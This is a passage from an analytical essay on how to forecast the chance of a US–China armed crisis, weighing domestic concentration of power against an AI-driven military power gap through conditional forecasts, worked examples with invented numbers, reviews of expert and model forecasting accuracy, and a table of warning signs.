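Scenario writers can describe a change of regime without estimating how likely it is. A forecaster needs that estimate, along with definitions clear enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether an event had happened. Farrell and his co-authors supplied neither in 2022, so anyone who wants to test their claim has to start by choosing some. These would do for an example:

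- A serious armed crisis: American and Chinese forces fire on each other and at least one person dies.
- Concentrated power: the leader in Washington or Beijing has become clearly harder to restrain than in 2026, in the judgement of a panel of specialists chosen in advance.
- A large power gap: one country's best AI is at least 18 months ahead of the other's, and its armed forces use it widely.

The panel would judge the regimes and the power gap at the end of 2028, and the forecast would cover crises in the ten years after that. The panel would judge first because a war can concentrate power. If it waited until 2038, it might conclude that a strong president had caused a crisis when the crisis had strengthened the president.

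### Conditional forecasting

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. To include domestic politics, a forecaster estimates the chance of each domestic outcome and the chance of a crisis given that outcome, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that power becomes concentrated, and a crisis is 18 percent likely if it does and 8 percent likely if it doesn't. The overall chance of a crisis is then 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8, or 10 percent. A forecaster who assumed that the regimes would stay the same would estimate 8 percent.

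Most formal models of the AI race make that assumption. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) treats the United States and China as two players in a game. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is each player's better choice whatever the other does. A model like this can give the chance of conflict for one pair of regimes. Finding the chance for another pair would require running the model again with different payoffs, such as those of a leader who expects to be overthrown after a retreat.

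Each extra condition multiplies the number of cases, so it helps to find the few conditions that matter most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this on the debate about AI risk. They asked experts for questions whose answers would change their estimate of a later event, and arranged the questions in a simple diagram. The same approach can show where forecasters disagree. A realist might put the chance of a crisis at 10 percent whoever governs, while someone who thinks regimes matter might say 18 percent if power is concentrated and 8 percent if it isn't. Learning whether American democracy will weaken would change the second forecast but not the realist's.

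A conditional forecast does not show that the condition causes the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election after which the economy may well be bad if the Democrats win, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, years of tension over Taiwan could lead Congress to give the president more power and also make a clash more likely. Clashes would then be more common when the president has more power, even if restraining the president would have prevented none of them. A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing cases with the same level of tension, but each yes-or-no condition added doubles the number of cases to estimate, and ten conditions produce 1,024.

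No human panel would estimate 1,024 combinations, but AI forecasters could. On ordinary questions they are now about as good as the best people. In a tournament reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. But according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts there still think they trail the best human forecasters on these. The institute is now testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real dispute like the one over Taiwan.

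### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster settles on these ten-year chances of a serious armed crisis.

| | Small power gap | Large power gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained leaders | 5% | 10% |
| Concentrated power | 12% | 25% |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average chance is 13 percent. Moving from constrained leaders to concentrated power at home raises it by 11 points, from 7.5 to 18.5 percent. A large power gap raises it by 9 points, from 8.5 to 17.5 percent.

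Another way to compare the domestic difference and the power gap is by how much each contributes to the variance of the four values, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The values are 8, 3, 1 and 12 points from the mean, so the variance is 54.5. The domestic difference accounts for 30.25 of that (half of 11, squared) and the power gap for 20.25 (half of 9, squared). The remaining 4 comes from their interaction, because concentrated power adds 7 points to the risk when the power gap is small but 15 when it is large.

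On these numbers, the thesis looks right. But now suppose concentrated power is only 5 percent likely, and leave everything else alone.

| Variance, in squared percentage points | Concentrated power 50% likely | Concentrated power 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic change | 30.25 | 5.7 |
| Power gap | 20.25 | 7.3 |
| Interaction | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 54.5 | 13.8 |

The power gap now contributes more, even though concentrated power is as dangerous as before. Whether domestic change matters more depends on how likely each change is and on its effects. With these figures, domestic change contributes more than the power gap only if the chance of concentrated power is between about 7 and 67 percent.

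The upper limit exists because a change that almost everyone expects can account for much of the danger while explaining little of the uncertainty. If concentrated power were 90 percent likely, the average risk would be over 17 percent, but most of the remaining uncertainty would be about the power gap. China may already be in roughly this position. If Xi Jinping is effectively unconstrained today, a forecaster would learn little from further concentration of power in Beijing, and the domestic uncertainty would be mostly about the United States and the Chinese succession.

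The split also leaves out AI, since power can become concentrated for many other reasons. To measure AI's own effect, a forecaster has to estimate each chance with and without it. Suppose AI raises the chance of concentrated power from 10 to 30 percent and the chance of a large gap from 30 to 50 percent. Using the crisis estimates in the first table, the overall risk rises from 7.4 to 10.8 percent. The higher chance of concentrated power would add 1.9 points on its own and the higher chance of a large gap would add 1.2, while the remaining 0.3 comes from the two changes combined. This is probably the closest a forecaster can come to putting a number on the thesis. The calculation still assumes that the two changes are independent. If a large gap and concentrated power only ever occurred together, the forecaster would see only the 5 percent and 25 percent cases and could credit the difference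 to either cause.

### How well experts and models forecast regime change

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Tetlock then collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules, such as assuming that the current trend would continue, had predicted better than the experts. Later tournaments identified "superforecasters" who did much better, but mostly on questions that were settled within a year or so. A ten-year forecast about China and the United States is much harder.

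Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* checked more recent predictions, which political scientists had made for Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy. The predictions covered 69 bad events, such as deadly violence over an election result. On average, the experts gave these events a 45 percent chance, and 22 percent of them happened. Forecasting error is usually measured as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20. The group's median forecast scored 0.17, and also correcting for pessimism lowered that to 0.10. The correction was based on the same 69 events, so it would probably help less with new ones. The uncorrected median was still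 informative, since only 1 of the 40 events it put below 50 percent happened, compared with 13 of the 16 it put above 75 percent.

Statistical models can cover every country at once. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the best-known one, built by the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. The model used four variables to predict two years ahead which countries would suffer a civil war, a collapse of democracy or a similar upheaval. It classified over 80 percent of cases correctly, and the type of regime was the strongest predictor. The odds of upheaval were more than 30 times as high in democracies that combined flawed elections or limited participation with bitter factional rivalry as in full autocracies.

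The 80 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers compared each upheaval with three stable cases, whereas upheavals began in only 1.9 percent of country-years. At that rate, if the model were right 80 percent of the time about both stable and unstable countries, it would catch 15 of the 19 upheavals in 1,000 country-years and raise 196 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its warnings would be right. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) also found, in *The Future is a Moving Target*, that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period the task force had used to test it, and then declined. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. If the causes of instability changed that much without AI, a model fitted to the years before AI deserves even less trust as a guide to how regimes will change with it.

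Models of this kind may also miss the change that matters most for this rivalry, which is one person gaining more power within an autocracy. Goldstone and colleagues count a shift towards autocracy as an upheaval if a country drops at least six points on the 21-point Polity scale within three years. China's Polity score was −7 both before and after Xi removed the presidential term limit. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, use a scale with four categories, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. They put the average chance that a country falls to a lower category at about 4 percent over two years, which would be about 18 percent over ten years if the risk stayed constant. China is already in the lowest category, so it cannot fall further however much power one person gains.

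In 2007, Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used countries' age structures to forecast which would gain or lose high levels of democracy between 2010 and 2020. In *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (2021), Cincotta judged the forecasts surprisingly good overall, though they predicted more liberalisation than occurred.

### How well they forecast coups and wars

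Coups are rarer than other upheavals and harder to forecast. In their project Predictive Heuristics, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward tested a model on the coup attempts of 2010 to 2019. Given one country-year with an attempt and one without, the model rated the one with the attempt as riskier 81 percent of the time. But attempts occurred in only 1.2 percent of country-years, and the model's average precision (the share of its warnings that were right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds) was 4.7 percent. That is about four times what guessing would achieve, but it still means about 20 false alarms for each correct warning.

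Forecasts of fighting show the same contrast. In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a model that uses only the pattern of past violence scored 0.93 for ranking over a 36-month forecast, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.27 for average precision. A model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) that also uses only past violence scored 0.30 for average precision on fighting that involves a state. It beat a 2020 version of VIEWS, an established early-warning system that uses economic and political data as well.

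Forecasts of violence based only on past violence are hard to beat. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, invited teams from 13 institutions to forecast deaths in armed conflict from July 2024 to June 2025. As of February 2025, the leader was a benchmark that assumes each country's coming months will resemble its recent ones. This works because most wars that will kill people next month are already under way. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) identifies predicting when a crisis will begin, as distinct from whether one will continue, as a central problem in the field. Forecasting a war between the United States and China raises this problem because the war would be a new one.

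Researchers have done much less to predict wars between states. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) calls violent international conflict "notoriously hard to predict" and notes that few researchers have tried. In *Triangulating War* (2018), a model fitted to data from 1816 to 1990 forecast deadly disputes from 1991 to 2001. Adding information about each country's wider network of relations improved its ranking of cases by risk. HCSS's *Catching the trigger* uses monthly news data, but half the cases in its sample are conflicts. Its success rate would not carry over to real conditions, where nearly every pair of countries is at peace in nearly every month.

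For the United States and China, a forecaster might do as well with Laplace's rule of thumb, which adds one to the number of times something has happened and divides by the number of chances it had plus two. American and Chinese forces did not fight each other in any of the five decades from the 1970s to the 2010s, so the rule gives 1 in 7, or 14 percent, for the next decade. If the count starts in 1950, two of the seven decades contain fighting, because it includes the Korean War and Chinese anti-aircraft units firing on American planes during the Vietnam War. The rule then gives 3 in 9, or 33 percent. The choice of starting date affects the forecast more here than either of the changes in the invented example.

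### Forecasts of AI

People who follow AI have also predicted it badly, and nearly all of them underestimated its progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

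The people with the best record of forecasting geopolitics were therefore among the worst at forecasting AI, and a forecast of this rivalry needs both kinds of knowledge. One remedy is to take the dates of AI developments from AI specialists and the political estimates from people who have forecast politics well.

If American and Chinese models both improve faster than expected, the gap between them need not grow, so fast progress alone is not a reason to raise the forecast chance of a large power gap. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Fast progress in models should shift a forecaster's estimates of hacking and code-breaking more than estimates of anything that depends on armies, ministries or whole economies adopting the technology.

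### Signs to watch

New evidence can change the forecast's estimated chance of concentrated power, of a large gap, or of a crisis within each case.

| Sign | Route | Effect on the estimate | Evidence from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and courts restrain the leader less | Domestic | Concentrated power more likely | Scores already very low |
| One person makes more of the decisions | Domestic | Concentrated power more likely | Outsiders infer it from appointments and purges |
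| One office gains sole control over advanced models | Domestic | Concentrated power more likely | Party instructions to companies are mostly secret |
| Xi names a successor with independent support | Domestic | Concentrated power less likely | Visible, but only after the decision |
| Lead in models grows and armed forces adopt them | External | Large gap more likely | Public models are easy to test, military use is not |
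| Governments disclose less about military AI | External | Crisis more likely in every case | Little disclosure to begin with |
| Both governments use their AI incident channel | External | Crisis less likely in every case | Either side may keep its use quiet |

How much a sign should change the forecast depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the change is happening than if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of concentrated power at 20 percent, then sees a sign that is three times as likely if power is concentrating as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a 43 percent chance. If the chance of a large gap is 50 percent, the risk of a crisis rises by 2.5 percentage points under the invented figures. A sign that would appear either way, such as a speech praising the leader, should hardly change the forecast.

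The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes yearly measures for the first two rows, including how far the legislature and the courts constrain the executive and how far power rests with a single individual. Its liberal democracy score for the United States fell 24 percent in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of this to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, but finds elections largely unaffected so far.

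A forecaster should take this seriously but not convert it directly into a risk of war, because the overall score also covers civil liberties and the media, which have less to do with whether anyone can stop a president from using force. V-Dem also relies on experts' judgements, and Bright Line Watch's experts were too pessimistic about American democracy. Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that growing pessimism among the experts who score countries may explain part of the recent worldwide decline in such scores. But Little found that specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other political scientists, which is a reason to trust the specialists' scores more.

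The useful facts about control over advanced models are who can order a change to a model's instructions, whether anyone outside the president's or general secretary's staff sees the order, and whether legislators and courts have access to models of similar quality. Researchers can learn some of this from American contracts, lawsuits and resignations. In China, they have procurement notices and published rules, which show what the state buys but not who could refuse an order.

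Secrecy about military AI is harder to interpret, because a government might be hiding either a breakthrough or the lack of one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI often work identically, so a rival could check a system's purpose only by seeing military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on special hardware or watermarks to identify military systems. Progress towards such an agreement would lower the chance of a crisis in all four cases, even if neither the regimes nor the power gap changed.

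### Are such numbers false precision?

A critic could fairly object that nobody knows whether the chance of a crisis under concentrated power and a small gap is 12 percent or 8. In the invented example, that difference determines whether domestic change or the power gap matters more. Domestic change has the larger effect at 12 percent, but at 8 percent it moves the risk by 9 points and the power gap moves it by 11. When all four cases are equally likely, the ranking depends only on whether concentrated power with a small gap is more dangerous than constrained leaders with a large one. Research on regimes and war cannot settle a difference of two points, so the critic would be right to reject any claim, based on these numbers, that domestic change matters more.

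Other results hold with either figure. The combination of concentrated power and a large gap is by far the most dangerous case, and the domestic share shrinks if concentrated power is very unlikely. A forecaster can test the conclusions by replacing each number with a range, say 6 to 20 percent instead of 12, and then report only those that hold across the ranges. PRIO similarly asked its contestants for a full range of outcomes, because an average of ten expected deaths can include a small chance of a thousand.

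The forecasts would still involve guesswork without the numbers. In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In a 2018 study of a large forecasting tournament, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that forecasts became less accurate when their numbers were rounded into a few broad categories, like those that words such as "likely" stand for.

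One decade can't show whether a 13 percent forecast was any good. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, forecasters gave a 28 percent chance to a coup within six months, and one then took place in Madagascar. Their forecast may still have been good, because events with that probability should happen more than a quarter of the time. It takes many forecasts to show whether a forecaster is reliable. It is therefore more practical to score forecasters on parts of the problem that will be settled sooner, such as whether the 2027 party congress produces a successor, whether a president defies a court order, or whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models exceeds a year. Someone who does well on a few dozen of these deserves some trust on the ten-year question, though the chance of war in each of the four cases would still be largely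 a judgement.
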